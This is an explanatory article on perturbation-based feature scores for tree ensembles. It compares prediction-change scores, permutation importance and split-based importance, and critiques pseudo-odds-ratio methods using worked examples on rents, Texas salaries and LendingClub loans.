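# Perturbation-based sensitivity analysis of tree ensembles: what pseudo-coefficients can and cannot show

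## Tree ensembles, and what it means to perturb an input

A tree ensemble is a statistical model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, often hundreds, into one. The two common kinds are random forests, which average the trees' predictions, and gradient-boosted trees, which add them up. Both learn from a table in which each row is a case, such as an apartment or a stretch of road. One column holds the outcome to be predicted, and each of the others holds a feature, or input variable.

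Tree ensembles predict well on data of this kind, but inspecting them doesn't reveal how a given feature affects their predictions. Perturbation-based sensitivity analysis is a common way to investigate this. The analyst changes the values of one feature, keeps the other features and the trained model fixed, and records how the model's output or error changes. The average change becomes the feature's score, which takes only a few lines of code to compute but more care to interpret.

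### From one tree to many

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. For example, a tree that predicts the monthly rent of an apartment might first test whether the floor area is under 50 square meters. If so, it predicts $900. If not, it tests whether the nearest station is more than 1 kilometer away, and predicts $1,200 if it is and $1,500 if it isn't. These three end points are the tree's leaves, and every apartment lands in exactly one. During training, a program tries many tests, keeps the ones that best separate high rents from low ones, and gives each leaf the average rent of the training apartments that landed there.

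A single large tree tends to fit the noise in its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging the predictions of many trees. It grows each tree on a different random resample of the rows, usually with only a few randomly chosen features available at each split, so that their errors differ. If three trees predict $900, $1,200 and $1,500, the forest predicts $1,200.

Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, training each on the residuals, the gaps between the true outcomes and the model's predictions so far. The program then adds a fraction of the new tree's output to the running total. If an apartment rents for $1,450 and the current prediction is $1,200, a new tree that predicts the missing $250, scaled by a typical fraction of 0.1, moves the prediction to $1,225. The next tree starts from there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing nonlinear and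 interaction mechanisms of resource and environmental carrying capacity*, used XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, to model the environmental strain on Chinese provinces from 18 features. Their model had 100 trees of up to three successive tests each, which is small by current standards but can still hold 800 leaf values.

All of these models are step functions. The rent tree's prediction stays the same as floor area rises from 30 to 49 square meters, then jumps at 50. Averaging or adding many trees produces more, smaller jumps, but the prediction is still flat between them. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, and nothing in the model corresponds to "dollars per square meter". Some analysts smooth out the steps before perturbing the inputs. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Urbanization processes widen global divergence in extreme temperature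 variability*, trained boosted trees on data from 10,522 cities, fitted smooth curves to a feature-by-feature breakdown of the predictions, and moved the inputs slightly up and down along those curves.

### What a regression coefficient tells its reader

A linear regression does contain the missing number, because it predicts the outcome as a constant plus each feature multiplied by a coefficient. The lecture notes *Interpreting Regressors* define a feature's coefficient as the difference in mean outcome associated with one more unit of that feature, with all the other features in the model held constant. If the coefficient of floor area is 18, apartments that differ by one square meter and match on everything else in the model differ in rent by $18 on average. This difference is the same for a studio and a penthouse because the model is a straight line.

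"Associated with" means that the sentence compares different apartments. It doesn't imply that a landlord who enlarges an apartment will collect another $18. "Held constant" distinguishes this comparison from a plot of rent against area alone, which would also reflect whatever else large apartments tend to have. The guide to coefficients in the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, draws the same contrast. It also warns that an interpretation of a model need not carry over to the process that generated the data.

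Still, it is convenient to describe a feature's effect as the change in the prediction for "one unit more of x, all else equal." This description has units and a direction, and readers of regression tables are used to it. When a forest predicts better than the regression, people understandably want to describe the forest the same way. Pseudo-coefficients attempt to make this possible by averaging the signed change in the model's output per chosen step in one feature and reporting the result as if it were a regression coefficient.

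### Two scores from four apartments

People often confuse the two kinds of perturbation score. One measures how much the *prediction* changes, and the other measures how much the *error* grows. We can compute both for the small rent tree using the four apartments in the table, which were not in its training data.

| Apartment | Area (m²) | Station (km) | True rent | Predicted rent | Predicted, area + 10 m² | Predicted, areas swapped |
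|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 0.5 | $950 | $900 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 2 | 45 | 2.0 | $850 | $900 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.0 | $1,250 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $900 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.5 | $1,450 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $900 |

To compute the prediction-change score, we add 10 square meters to every apartment and run the tree again. The predictions change by +$600, +$300, $0 and $0, an average of +$225 per 10 square meters. Adding 1 kilometer to the distance from the station changes only apartment 4's prediction, by −$300, for an average of −$75. These scores are signed dollar amounts, and we don't need the true rents to compute them. But no single prediction changes by $225, and adding 1 square meter instead of 10 would have changed none of the four predictions.

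To compute the error-change score, we shuffle the areas instead. In the last column, apartments 1 and 3 have swapped areas, and so have 2 and 4. The tree's predictions were originally off by $50 each. They are now off by $550, $350, $350 and $550, an average of $450, so the average error has risen by $400. Swapping the station distances in the same way raises the average error by $100, from $50 to $150. This rise in a model's error when one feature's values are shuffled across the rows is called permutation importance. Because the result depends on the shuffle, the procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* averages over several. Across all 24 orderings of the four apartments, the average rise is $200 for area and $50 for distance.

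Permutation importance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers predictions. A score of $200 for area could mean that larger apartments get higher predictions or lower ones, and a score slightly below zero can arise by chance when a feature is useless. Permutation importance also requires the true outcomes. If all four apartments had in fact rented for $1,200, the prediction-change score for area would still be +$225, because the tree would be unchanged. But the tree would gain no accuracy from area despite depending on it as heavily as before, so the average rise in error over the 24 orderings would be exactly zero.

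A signed score can also be near zero for a feature the model uses. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two independent features, the second of which averages zero. Raising the first feature increases the prediction in some rows and decreases it in others, and the changes cancel in the average. A signed score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature, and an analyst should look at the row-by-row changes before concluding that it does.

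The two families differ in the quantity the analyst records, and the same way of changing the input can serve either. In *Graph neural network modeling of pedestrian space vitality in campus waterfront space*, the researchers shuffled each of nine features 30 times, as for permutation importance, but recorded the absolute change in the prediction, so their score does not use the true outcomes. The label "sensitivity analysis" is an even less reliable guide to which family a method belongs to. Zhang and colleagues used it for a robustness test that disturbed their model's inputs at two levels and reported the overall error, with no score for any single feature.

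### The importance that tree software prints

Many tree programs print a column of "feature importances" by default, usually computed without perturbing inputs or making new predictions. These are split-based importances, also known as mean decrease in impurity, and they are calculated from the splits made during training. Each test in a tree divides a group of training rows into two more uniform groups. The program credits the reduction in the spread of outcomes to the feature tested, then totals each feature's credits over all the trees. Suppose the program had grown the rent tree's two splits on the four apartments in the table. The squared deviations of the true rents from their mean add up to 227,500. The split on area cuts the total to 25,000, and the split on distance removes another 20,000, so area gets 91 percent of the credit and distance 9 percent.

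Because the credits come from training data, a feature can earn them by helping the model memorize noise. Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Beware Default Random Forest Importances* by adding a column of random numbers to data on New York apartment listings. In a forest that predicted rent, the number of bathrooms ranked first by split-based importance but last among the real features by permutation importance. In a second forest, which predicted how many inquiries a listing would attract, split-based importance ranked the random column well above the number of bedrooms, while permutation importance ranked the random column last. Split-based importance favors features with many distinct values, such as a column of random decimals, because they give the program more places to split. Raskutti and colleagues make the more basic objection that split-based importance isn't based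 on a single definition of relevance. If two columns are identical, which of them gets the credit depends on how the program breaks ties.

### Three questions that a score might answer

Raskutti and colleagues approach feature importance by asking what would have to be true for a feature not to matter. They work through several definitions, which fall under three questions.

The question *what does this model use?* concerns only the trained model. A feature is irrelevant in this sense if changing it alone never changes the model's output, whatever the other inputs are. In the rent tree, changing area alone can move the prediction by as much as $600, and changing distance alone can move it by as much as $300.

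One can also ask what information the data contain about the outcome, regardless of any particular model. The answer depends on whether we consider a feature by itself or what it adds to the others. For example, suppose the outcome is whether two fair coin tosses differ. Knowing one toss doesn't help us guess the outcome, but the two together determine it.

*What would happen if someone changed the variable?* The answer is a causal effect, the change in the real outcome that intervening on the variable would produce.

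The answers can differ even in very simple cases. In one example in *Null importance*, two features are exact copies, the outcome equals their shared value, and the model predicts their average. Changing one copy alone moves the prediction by half as much, so the model uses that copy, but anyone who knows one copy learns nothing from the other. In another example, one variable affects a second, which affects the outcome. Once the second is known, the first adds no information about the outcome, but intervening on the first would still change the outcome. When a feature is randomly assigned, two of the questions have the same answer, because the feature is associated with the outcome if and only if it has a causal effect on it. Most datasets people use with forests do not come from such experiments.

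Both families of perturbation score answer the first question, since both hold the trained model fixed. This is obvious for prediction change. Simulations by Raskutti and colleagues indicate that it is also true of permutation importance, although that score uses the true outcomes and so looks more like an answer to the second question. Across ten kinds of artificial data, permutation importance identified the same features as two methods that examine only the prediction function. When features came in nearly identical pairs, it gave high scores to copies that added almost no information. The researchers made these predictions with the true formula behind the data, so a badly trained model can't explain the results.

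### Road repairs in Xinjiang

Jia, An and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Machine learning approaches for predicting preventive maintenance costs of expressways in Xinjiang*. They collected data on 239 maintenance projects on 13 expressways and trained an XGBoost model on the 95 that involved crack filling. The model's five features are four indices of pavement condition and the quantity of work. They varied each feature by 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent in both directions, kept the other four constant, and recorded the change in predicted cost. A 20 percent change in the quantity of work changed the predicted cost by about 16.5 percent, the largest effect of any feature.

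They also report split-based importance, which gives the quantity of work a 33.61 percent share. For surface sealing, where their model is a random forest, the response is about 25 percent and the share is 90.96 percent. That response is about one and a half times as large as the one for crack filling, while the share is 2.7 times as large. The two ratios can differ because the response measures how far the predictions move and the share measures how the trees divided up their training data.

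Jia and colleagues conclude that the quantity of work is "a major driver of cost variation" and that budgets should take it into account. This moves from the first question to the third, which is safe here only because everyone already knows that more work costs more. Pavement condition is a harder case. A higher value on the index of surface damage means a road in better shape, and the researchers included the index because deterioration goes with heavier use of sealing material. Cost should therefore fall as the index rises, but in the crack-filling model the predicted cost rises. Part of the reason may be that the perturbation holds the quantity of work constant, while much of the extra cost of a damaged road presumably comes from the extra work it needs. Whatever the explanation, the response is a fact about a model trained on a few dozen projects. A highway agency that took it for a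 causal effect would conclude that it could reduce crack-filling costs by letting its roads deteriorate.

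## University salaries in Texas: building pseudo-coefficients from a boosted-tree model

The road-repair models predicted a sum of money, but many models predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient recovers. Analysts usually use logistic regression for such outcomes, and their readers expect odds ratios. In *Get Your "all-else-held-equal" Odds-Ratio Story for Non-Linear Models!*, an R tutorial, Manuel Amunategui shows how to get a similar number from boosted trees. He credits the algorithm to a colleague, Tristan Markwell.

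His example uses a September 2015 salary table for the Texas A&M University System from the *Texas Tribune*. An XGBoost model predicts whether each employee earns more than the median salary. Its features include sex, full-time or part-time status, a code for minority group, the months in the employee's annual term, and years of service.

### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.50 means odds of 1, and 0.80 means odds of 4. Logistic regression predicts the natural logarithm of the odds as a constant plus the sum of each feature multiplied by its coefficient. Increasing a feature by one unit therefore adds its coefficient to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor called the odds ratio. A coefficient of 0.2 gives an odds ratio of about 1.22.

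Log-odds can take any value, so a straight line on that scale never gives a probability below 0 or above 1. However, *Conceptual framework*, a chapter in the guide to the marginaleffects statistics package, describes the scale as very difficult for most people to reason about.

Amunategui's trees work on the same scale. With the settings he chose, XGBoost adds up the trees' outputs as log-odds, then converts the total to a probability. The trees have no fixed amount per unit of a feature, so his algorithm estimates an amount per unit separately at each value of the feature.

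### From two predictions to a pseudo-odds ratio

The algorithm takes one feature at a time, and for each it goes through these steps:

1. List the feature's distinct values in increasing order, and set the jump at a twentieth of their number, or one place if that is larger. With 100 distinct values, the jump is five places.
2. Replace every employee's value with the one five places higher, leave the other features alone, and run the trained model again.
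3. Do the same with the value five places lower.
4. Convert both predictions to log-odds, subtract the lower one from the upper one, and divide by the distance between the two feature values. The result is a slope per unit of the feature.
5. Average the slopes of all employees who share the same original value.
6. Exponentiate the average. This gives the pseudo-odds ratio at that value.

Suppose an employee has 10 years of service, and the jumps go down to 9 years and up to 11. The model predicts a probability of 0.40 at 9 years and 0.50 at 11. The log-odds rise from −0.405 to 0 over those two years, or by about 0.203 a year. Exponentiating 0.203 gives an odds ratio of about 1.22 per year, while the probability rises by 0.05 a year. The table adds two other hypothetical employees with the same length of service.

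| Employee | Prediction at 9 years | Prediction at 11 years | Log-odds slope per year | Odds ratio per year | Change in probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.203 | 1.22 | +0.050 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.93 | +0.195 | 1.21 | +0.015 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.102 | 0.90 | −0.025 |

The three slopes average 0.098, so the pseudo-odds ratio at 10 years is 1.10. Employees A and B have nearly the same odds ratio, although A's probability rises more than three times as fast as B's. C's prediction falls, which pulls the average slope toward zero.

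The log-odds slopes should be averaged before exponentiating. If the odds are multiplied by 1.25 for one employee and by 0.80 for another, the changes cancel. The average log-odds slope is zero, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. Averaging the ratios themselves would give 1.025.

This calculation does not use the prediction at the employee's real value of 10 years. The code uses the original prediction only for features with two values, such as sex, where a jump is possible in just one direction, and compares it with the prediction after the jump.

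Amunategui describes the method as a shift of "one unit" up and down, but the code moves by places in the sorted list. For years of service, the size of the shift therefore depends on how close together the hiring dates are. Dividing by that size gives a figure per year, but it may differ from the result of shifting by exactly one year.

### Adding up ratios that should multiply

The pseudo-odds ratios, one for each length of service, form a jagged curve. Amunategui smooths it with a moving average whose window covers a fifth of the distinct values. More service raises the predicted odds where the curve is above 1 and lowers them where it is below 1. He cuts the smoothed curve into boxes wherever it crosses 1 or a line one standard deviation above or below 1, and gives each box a height based on the ratios inside it.

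He then turns the boxes into a chart of "pseudo odds". For each box, the code subtracts 1 from the height, multiplies by the width in years, and adds the result to a running total. Finally, it shifts the line so that an employee with the median length of service has odds of 1.

Odds ratios shouldn't be added like this. If the odds grow by a factor of 1.22 each year, they grow by a factor of 1.22^5, or about 2.7, over five years. Amunategui's code would add 0.22 to 1 five times and get 2.1. When the ratio is below 1, the sum can even turn negative, which odds can't be. Six years at a ratio of 0.80 reduce the odds to 0.26 of their starting value, but the running total reaches −0.2. Adding the log-odds slopes and exponentiating at the end avoids this.

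The mistake has little effect in the salary example because the published line stays close to 1. With proper compounding, its peak would be about 1.22 instead of 1.20, and its starting point would be about 0.89 instead of 0.88. An analyst who reused the code on a stronger feature could be badly misled.

A second quirk is that the last box, at the right-hand end of the chart, uses the most extreme of the smoothed ratios inside it, while every other box uses the average. Amunategui describes the last box for years of service as "decreasing fast", and at least some of that steepness comes from this choice.

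### "20% better odds" at 28 years

Amunategui's main conclusion is that an employee's odds of being a top earner are best at 28 years of service, with "20% better odds" of earning above the median. He adds that new hires are "12% less likely than a tenured worker" to earn that much. A top earner here is anyone in the better-paid half of the workforce. The baseline is an employee with the median length of service, not a tenured worker, which at a university would suggest a professor with a permanent post.

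The smoothed pseudo-odds ratio drops from above 1 to below 1 at 28 years of service. On average, adding service raises the model's predictions before that point and lowers them after it. A single coefficient from an ordinary logistic regression would not have shown this reversal.

The percentages are less sound because they are changes in odds reported as changes in likelihood. About half the employees earn above the median, so an even chance is a natural starting point. Odds that are 20 percent better raise the probability from 50 percent to 54.5 percent, which makes the employee 9 percent more likely to be in the upper half. Odds that are 12 percent worse lower it to 46.8 percent, which makes the new worker about 6 percent less likely, rather than 12 percent less likely, to be in the upper half.

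The gap between the relative changes in odds and probability depends on the starting probability. A 20 percent increase in the odds raises a probability of 5 percent to 5.9 percent, a relative increase of nearly 20 percent, but raises a probability of 90 percent only to 91.5 percent, a relative increase of less than 2 percent.

The confusion is also common in medicine, where it can affect treatment decisions. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the example of a trial in which 85 percent of patients survive on a drug and 70 percent on a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients on the drug are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. Careful wording may not prevent the mistake. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* warns that journalists and other readers naturally take "2.7 times the odds" to mean "2.7 times more likely". In its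 example of a subsidy for malaria tests, the ratio of probabilities was 1.45.

Amunategui makes a larger error in reading a second feature, the months in an employee's annual term. He takes its chart to mean "a 10% odds of being under the median salary" during the "first 7 terms". Odds of 10 percent literally mean a probability of about 9 percent. But the chart can only mean that the odds of an above-median salary are about 10 percent lower than at the baseline, so the chance of being *under* the median is slightly above a half. The feature also appears to count months, not terms.

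### What the code does with the salary data

The published code leaves the outcome in the training data, which is a more serious problem than the wording. Amunategui passes XGBoost the whole table as input, including *AboveMedianSalary*, the column that also supplies the correct answers. The model could therefore learn to predict whether someone earns above the median by reading that column.

He removes the outcome column before computing the pseudo-coefficients, which reduces the harm from including it in training but doesn't eliminate it. Each tree could use a random 70 percent of the columns. A tree that could use the outcome would have split on it first, since no other feature separates the two groups perfectly. Without that column, such a tree can barely distinguish between employees. The curve for years of service must therefore come mostly from the minority of trees trained without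 the outcome, so it is probably flatter than the curve from a properly trained model.

The training settings also flatten it. XGBoost here adds 500 trees but scales each one by 0.002, so each tree closes roughly 0.2 percent of the remaining gap between the predictions and the data, and all 500 together close about 63 percent of the initial gap. Even without the leaked column, and even if every tree isolated the same group of employees, a group in which 80 percent earn above the median would get a prediction of only about 69 percent, which lowers the odds from 4 to 2.2.

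Amunategui also computes the scores on the rows used to train the model, although the tutorial refers to a "test data set". This matters less for a prediction-change score than for permutation importance, because the calculation never compares predictions with true outcomes. But it leaves no check on whether the bumps in the curve would appear in a model trained on other employees, and Amunategui reports no margin of error.

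The code also mishandles the ends of the curve. An employee with very little service has no value five places lower to jump to. According to the tutorial, the code then uses a halfway point, but it actually enters a missing value. XGBoost accepts missing values and sends the row down a default branch at each split on that feature. The slope for a new employee is therefore the difference between a prediction for someone with slightly more service and a prediction for someone whose service is unknown, divided by the average width of the other jumps. Amunategui had filled every gap in the table before training, so the model had no examples of missing service to learn from. The claim about brand-new workers depends on this end of the curve.

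With the code repaired, a pseudo-odds ratio of 1.10 at 10 years would support this claim: "Among the employees in this table with 10 years of service, raising or lowering only the years-of-service entry changes this model's predicted odds of an above-median salary by a factor that averages 1.10 a year." Each qualifier is needed because the figure belongs to one trained model and one set of employees, and it describes edits to a table. It does not show whether an employee who stays another year improves her chances of a high salary.

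### The auto_ml library's feature responses

The Python library auto_ml, which automates the training of prediction models, also computes a score for each feature. Its documentation, auto_ml's *Feature Responses*, describes this score as the tree-based counterpart of a coefficient. The library takes up to 10,000 training rows by default and finds each feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. It raises the feature by one standard deviation in every row and averages the resulting changes in the predictions. It then repeats this with a decrease.

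The result is easier to compute than Amunategui's curve but less informative. Each feature gets one average for an increase and one for a decrease. If auto_ml scored years of service, those two averages could at most suggest a turning point at 28 years. However, the program averages changes in the prediction directly, so it needs neither log-odds nor an error-prone running total.

The documentation illustrates the approach's limits with passengers on the *Titanic*, using survival as the outcome and ticket fare as a feature. A higher fare might raise the predicted survival of third-class passengers and lower that of some first-class passengers, if the most expensive cabins were far from the main deck. Adding one standard deviation probably triples a third-class fare but increases a first-class fare only modestly. A third-class passenger with a tripled fare would probably have traveled in second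 class, but the program leaves the class unchanged, so the model makes a prediction for an unlikely passenger. The documentation describes the approach as "relatively experimental" and not based on any journal article its author knows of.

The documentation also makes a mistake about odds. According to the documentation, if the fare has a coefficient of 0.1 in a linear model, each extra unit of fare raises the likelihood of survival by 10 percent. In a logistic regression, that coefficient would multiply the odds by 1.105, raising an even chance to 52.5 percent. In an ordinary linear regression, it would add 10 percentage points, raising an even chance to 60 percent.

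Few people are likely to start using auto_ml now. Its developers have labelled it "unmaintained", according to the software directory ecosyste.ms, and piwheels, a repository of Python packages, lists its last release in February 2018. Newer tools use the same calculation, with more theory behind it.

### Three older statistics

This method has several precedents, though neither Amunategui nor the auto_ml documentation cites one. Economists and social scientists have long faced the problem that a coefficient in a nonlinear model isn't a direct effect on the outcome. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, describe the usual solution, the marginal effect, which is either the slope of the prediction with respect to a feature or the change in the prediction when the feature moves by a set amount. Averaging it over the rows of a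 dataset gives the average marginal effect.

Econometricians mostly use slopes, which don't help with trees because a tree's predictions are flat between jumps. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) use forward differences instead in their R package, *fmeffects*. For a row x and a step h, the effect is f(x + h) − f(x), where f is the model's prediction and only one feature (or a chosen few) changes. They describe the average over all rows as "akin to a beta coefficient", which is also what pseudo-coefficients are meant to be.

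Their package also measures how well a straight line between the two endpoints matches the model's predictions along the way, a check that Amunategui's method could use. A score of 1 means that the line fits perfectly, and a negative score means that a flat line at the average prediction would fit better. In the rent tree, adding 10 square meters carries both the 42-square-meter and the 45-square-meter apartment over the jump at 50. The larger apartment scores 0.67 because the jump comes halfway through the step, while the smaller one scores −0.08 because the jump comes near the end. For the smaller apartment, a slope of "$60 per square meter" would therefore describe the predictions less accurately than a flat line at their average.

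In *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components* (2007), Gelman and Pardoe started from the same question as Amunategui, which is how much the outcome differs with one more unit of an input. Their predictive comparison is the difference between two predictions divided by the difference between the two input values, with everything else held constant. This is the same calculation as step 4 of Amunategui's algorithm, except that Gelman and Pardoe work in probabilities. They prefer these to odds because, in their experience, social scientists find them more intuitive.

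The choice of scale can matter a lot, because most readers could picture a difference in probability but not a logistic regression coefficient. One logistic regression used data on 8,446 people convicted of felonies in 39 US counties to model whether they went to prison. A charge of murder, rape or robbery has a coefficient of 2.6 relative to minor categories such as driving offenses, which is an odds ratio of about 13. The average predictive comparison from the same model is 0.36, so such a charge goes with a probability of prison 36 percentage points higher than for a similar person on a lesser charge.

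Gelman and Pardoe also choose the changes more carefully. They borrow an input's new value from another row instead of moving it by a fixed amount, and they give more weight to rows that resemble the original on the other inputs, so that plausible changes count for more. They add up the changes in the prediction and the changes in the input separately before dividing, because ratios over very small steps are unstable. Amunategui's code divides row by row, so its results can be unstable where hiring dates are close together. Gelman and Pardoe also compute a standard error for each comparison. For machine-learning models, Palmer (2024) estimates error by bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. Palmer's measure is the slope of a curve of average predictions, and for an ordinary linear regression it equals the coefficient exactly.

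Engineers came to the idea through computer simulations. In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991), the statistician Max Morris described a way to find which inputs matter in a simulation with many inputs and no random element. His method starts from random settings, changes one input at a time, and records the resulting change in the output, called the "elementary effect". According to *Sampling Designs* in the documentation for pyDOE3 (a Python tool for planning experiments), the mean of an input's elementary effects indicates its overall influence, and their standard deviation indicates whether the effect is nonlinear or depends on other inputs.

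Amunategui's averaging discards the information in that standard deviation. In the table of three employees, the log-odds slopes have a mean of 0.098 and a standard deviation of 0.174. From that spread alone, a reader could tell that 1.10 does not describe any particular employee. But Morris's starting points come from a grid over the inputs' ranges. This suits a simulation whose inputs can be set freely, but many points on such a grid match no employee in a salary table.

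| Score | Change to the input | Quantity recorded | What the analyst reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-odds ratio (Amunategui) | Up and down by a twentieth of the distinct values | Log-odds per unit | One ratio for each value of the feature |
| Feature response (auto_ml) | Up, then down, by one standard deviation | Prediction | One average for each direction |
| Average marginal effect (Löwe and colleagues) | By a chosen step | Prediction | One average, or one for each subgroup |
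| Average predictive comparison (Gelman and Pardoe) | To values from other rows, with similar rows weighted more | Prediction per unit | One average with a standard error |
| Elementary effects (Morris) | One step from random starting points | Output of the simulation | Mean and standard deviation |

### Checking odds ratios from trees against known answers

Medical researchers have tested whether odds ratios taken from tree ensembles can be accurate. In *Risk estimation using probability machines*, Dasgupta, Szymczak and colleagues (2014) used a variant for yes-or-no features. They trained one random forest on people with a feature and another on people without it. They then ran everyone through both forests to get two probabilities per person, calculated each person's odds ratio, and averaged the ratios.

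Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on 1,000 artificial datasets with ten unrelated features, three of which affected the outcome. For all three, the typical estimate was very close to the true odds ratio, and the estimates varied only a little more than those from a correctly specified logistic regression. With 100 features, 20 of which mattered, the forests underestimated the effects and logistic regression exaggerated them. The researchers suspect that some of their forests had too little data to predict well.

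True odds ratios are unknown in real data, so *Estimating the odds ratio from the output scores of machine learning models* (2026) used data on temperature and health to compare odds ratios from boosted trees and random forests, computed in several ways, with those from logistic regression. For boosted trees, 87 percent of the estimates fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals from logistic regression. For random forests, the share was 60 percent for cardiovascular hospital admissions, 13 percent for overweight in infants, and zero for respiratory admissions.

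The good result for boosted trees is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the ten formulas include an adjustment factor taken from the logistic regression itself. Disagreeing with logistic regression doesn't prove the forests wrong, since people turn to forests when they doubt that logistic regression has the right shape. But forests and boosted trees trained on the same patients gave different odds ratios, so an analyst who reports only one set should name the model that produced it. Comparing the model's predicted probabilities with the observed rates before drawing a chart also helps. In the salary example, that comparison would have shown that the predictions were squeezed toward one half.

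## Loan applications: how the size and direction of the change alter the score

Amunategui's algorithm ignores the model's prediction at a feature's actual value. An experiment on loans shows how much this can hide. In *Model Interpretation and Explainability*, Kridel, Dineen and colleagues (2024, first published in 2020) scaled features up and down by several amounts and reported the output of four models each time.

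The researchers drew 20,000 loans from the public records of LendingClub, an American online lender, with equal numbers of good and bad loans. A loan was bad if the borrower defaulted or fell behind on payments. Boosted trees classified 94.1 percent of loans correctly, a random forest 90.0 percent, a logistic regression 88.4 percent and a neural network 87.7 percent. They have loan and credit-card applications in mind, but a lender couldn't use these models on new applicants because one of the main features is the total the borrower has paid so far.

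### Scaling the interest rate

Kridel and colleagues multiplied the interest rate (labelled "int" in the results) by the same factor for every loan in a held-out sample, left the other features unchanged, and ran the models again.

| Model | Rate × 0.8 | Rate × 0.9 | Actual rate | Rate × 1.1 | Rate × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.3015 | 0.2080 | 0.5320 | 0.4325 | 0.3525 |
| Random forest | 0.2525 | 0.3390 | 0.5380 | 0.5540 | 0.5480 |
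| Logistic regression | 0.0000 | 0.0015 | 0.5865 | 0.9480 | 0.9880 |
| Neural network | 0.5890 | 0.5875 | 0.5865 | 0.5855 | 0.5845 |

Cutting every interest rate by 10 percent lowers the boosted trees' output from 0.532 to 0.208, but raising every rate by 10 percent also lowers it, to 0.4325. Kridel and colleagues write that such a reversal would be hard to explain and would probably keep a model out of heavily regulated industries. American banks, for example, have to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down.

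The researchers call the output a predicted probability but don't state whether it refers to good loans or bad ones. The logistic regression's output rises with the interest rate and falls with total payments, which suggests bad loans. But the researchers describe the boosted trees' output as "incorrectly signed" when it falls with higher payments, which suggests good loans. Every number in the table is a multiple of 0.0005, so the numbers are probably shares of about 2,000 held-out loans that a model put in one class, rather than average probabilities. In that case, a loan affects the result only if the change moves it across the cutoff between the classes. The reversal appears under all of these interpretations.

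An analyst could calculate pseudo-coefficients from the table in several ways. A forward difference compares the output at the actual rate with the output after an increase, and a backward difference compares it with the output after a decrease. A central difference, like Amunategui's, compares the output after an increase with the output after a decrease. The results below are in percentage points of output per 10 percent rise in the rate.

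| Model | Forward, 10% step | Backward, 10% step | Central, 10% step | Central, 20% step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | −10.0 | +32.4 | +11.2 | +1.3 |
| Random forest | +1.6 | +19.9 | +10.8 | +7.4 |
| Logistic regression | +36.2 | +58.5 | +47.3 | +24.7 |
| Neural network | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The boosted-tree model is the same in every column, but the direction of the change determines whether a higher interest rate seems to raise or lower the output. The central difference gives a moderate positive effect with a 10 percent step and almost none with a 20 percent step.

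The forest's scores agree in sign but not in size, since its output drops steeply after a cut and barely moves after an increase. (The researchers' text describes a fall after increases as well. They tried factors up to 1.5, so this may refer to larger steps.)

Even the logistic regression's scores depend on the step, although the model has a single coefficient for the interest rate. If the outputs are shares of 2,000 loans, a 10 percent cut in the interest rate reduces the number in the class from 1,173 to 3. Doubling the cut can remove at most 3 more, so the effect per 10 percent shrinks. Kridel and colleagues consider this model too sensitive to the interest rate to deploy without more work.

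### Payments, income and loan grades

The boosted trees also respond unevenly to total payments. Raising them by 20 percent lowers the output by 4.7 percentage points, but cutting them by 20 percent lowers it by only 0.2 points. Changing annual income by up to 20 percent moves the average output by less than 0.6 points in every model. The models may not use income, or its effects on different borrowers may cancel out.

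A categorical feature such as a loan's grade can't go up or down by 10 percent, so the researchers picked random loans from outside a category and relabelled them as belonging to it until the category had doubled in size. They repeated this 25 times and averaged the results, which are shown here in percentage points.

| Category doubled | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
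|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade A | +9.6 | +1.9 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Grade D | −12.4 | −1.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Credit-card loan | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Kridel and colleagues were surprised that the grades had so little effect on the forest's predictions, because another importance method, SHAP, had ranked them as important. This may be partly because they averaged over every loan, although only the relabelled loans' predictions can change. A rare category therefore gets a small score even if it has a large effect on each loan moved into it.

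Löwe and colleagues avoid this in fmeffects by averaging only over the rows that change category. In one example, a random forest predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 731 days of data. Switching all 710 days without rain to rain lowers the prediction by an average of 803 rentals. Doubling the number of rainy days would switch only 21 days, and the average prediction over all 731 days would fall by about 23 rentals. The forest's response to rain is the same in both calculations, but one score is 35 times as large as the other.

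### What a step registers

Scholbeck and colleagues call the change in one row's prediction, f(x + h) − f(x), a forward marginal effect. In a tree ensemble, it equals the sum of the jumps between x and x + h.

The jumps needn't all go the same way. Suppose a loan has an interest rate of 12 percent, and as the rate rises, the model's output jumps up by 0.3 at 11.5 percent and down by 0.1 at 12.8 percent. Cutting the rate by a tenth, to 10.8 percent, lowers the output by 0.3, and raising it by a tenth, to 13.2 percent, lowers the output by 0.1. Changing the rate by 4 percent of its value in either direction has no effect. The central difference for the 10 percent step is +0.1, even though the output falls whether the rate is cut or raised by that amount.

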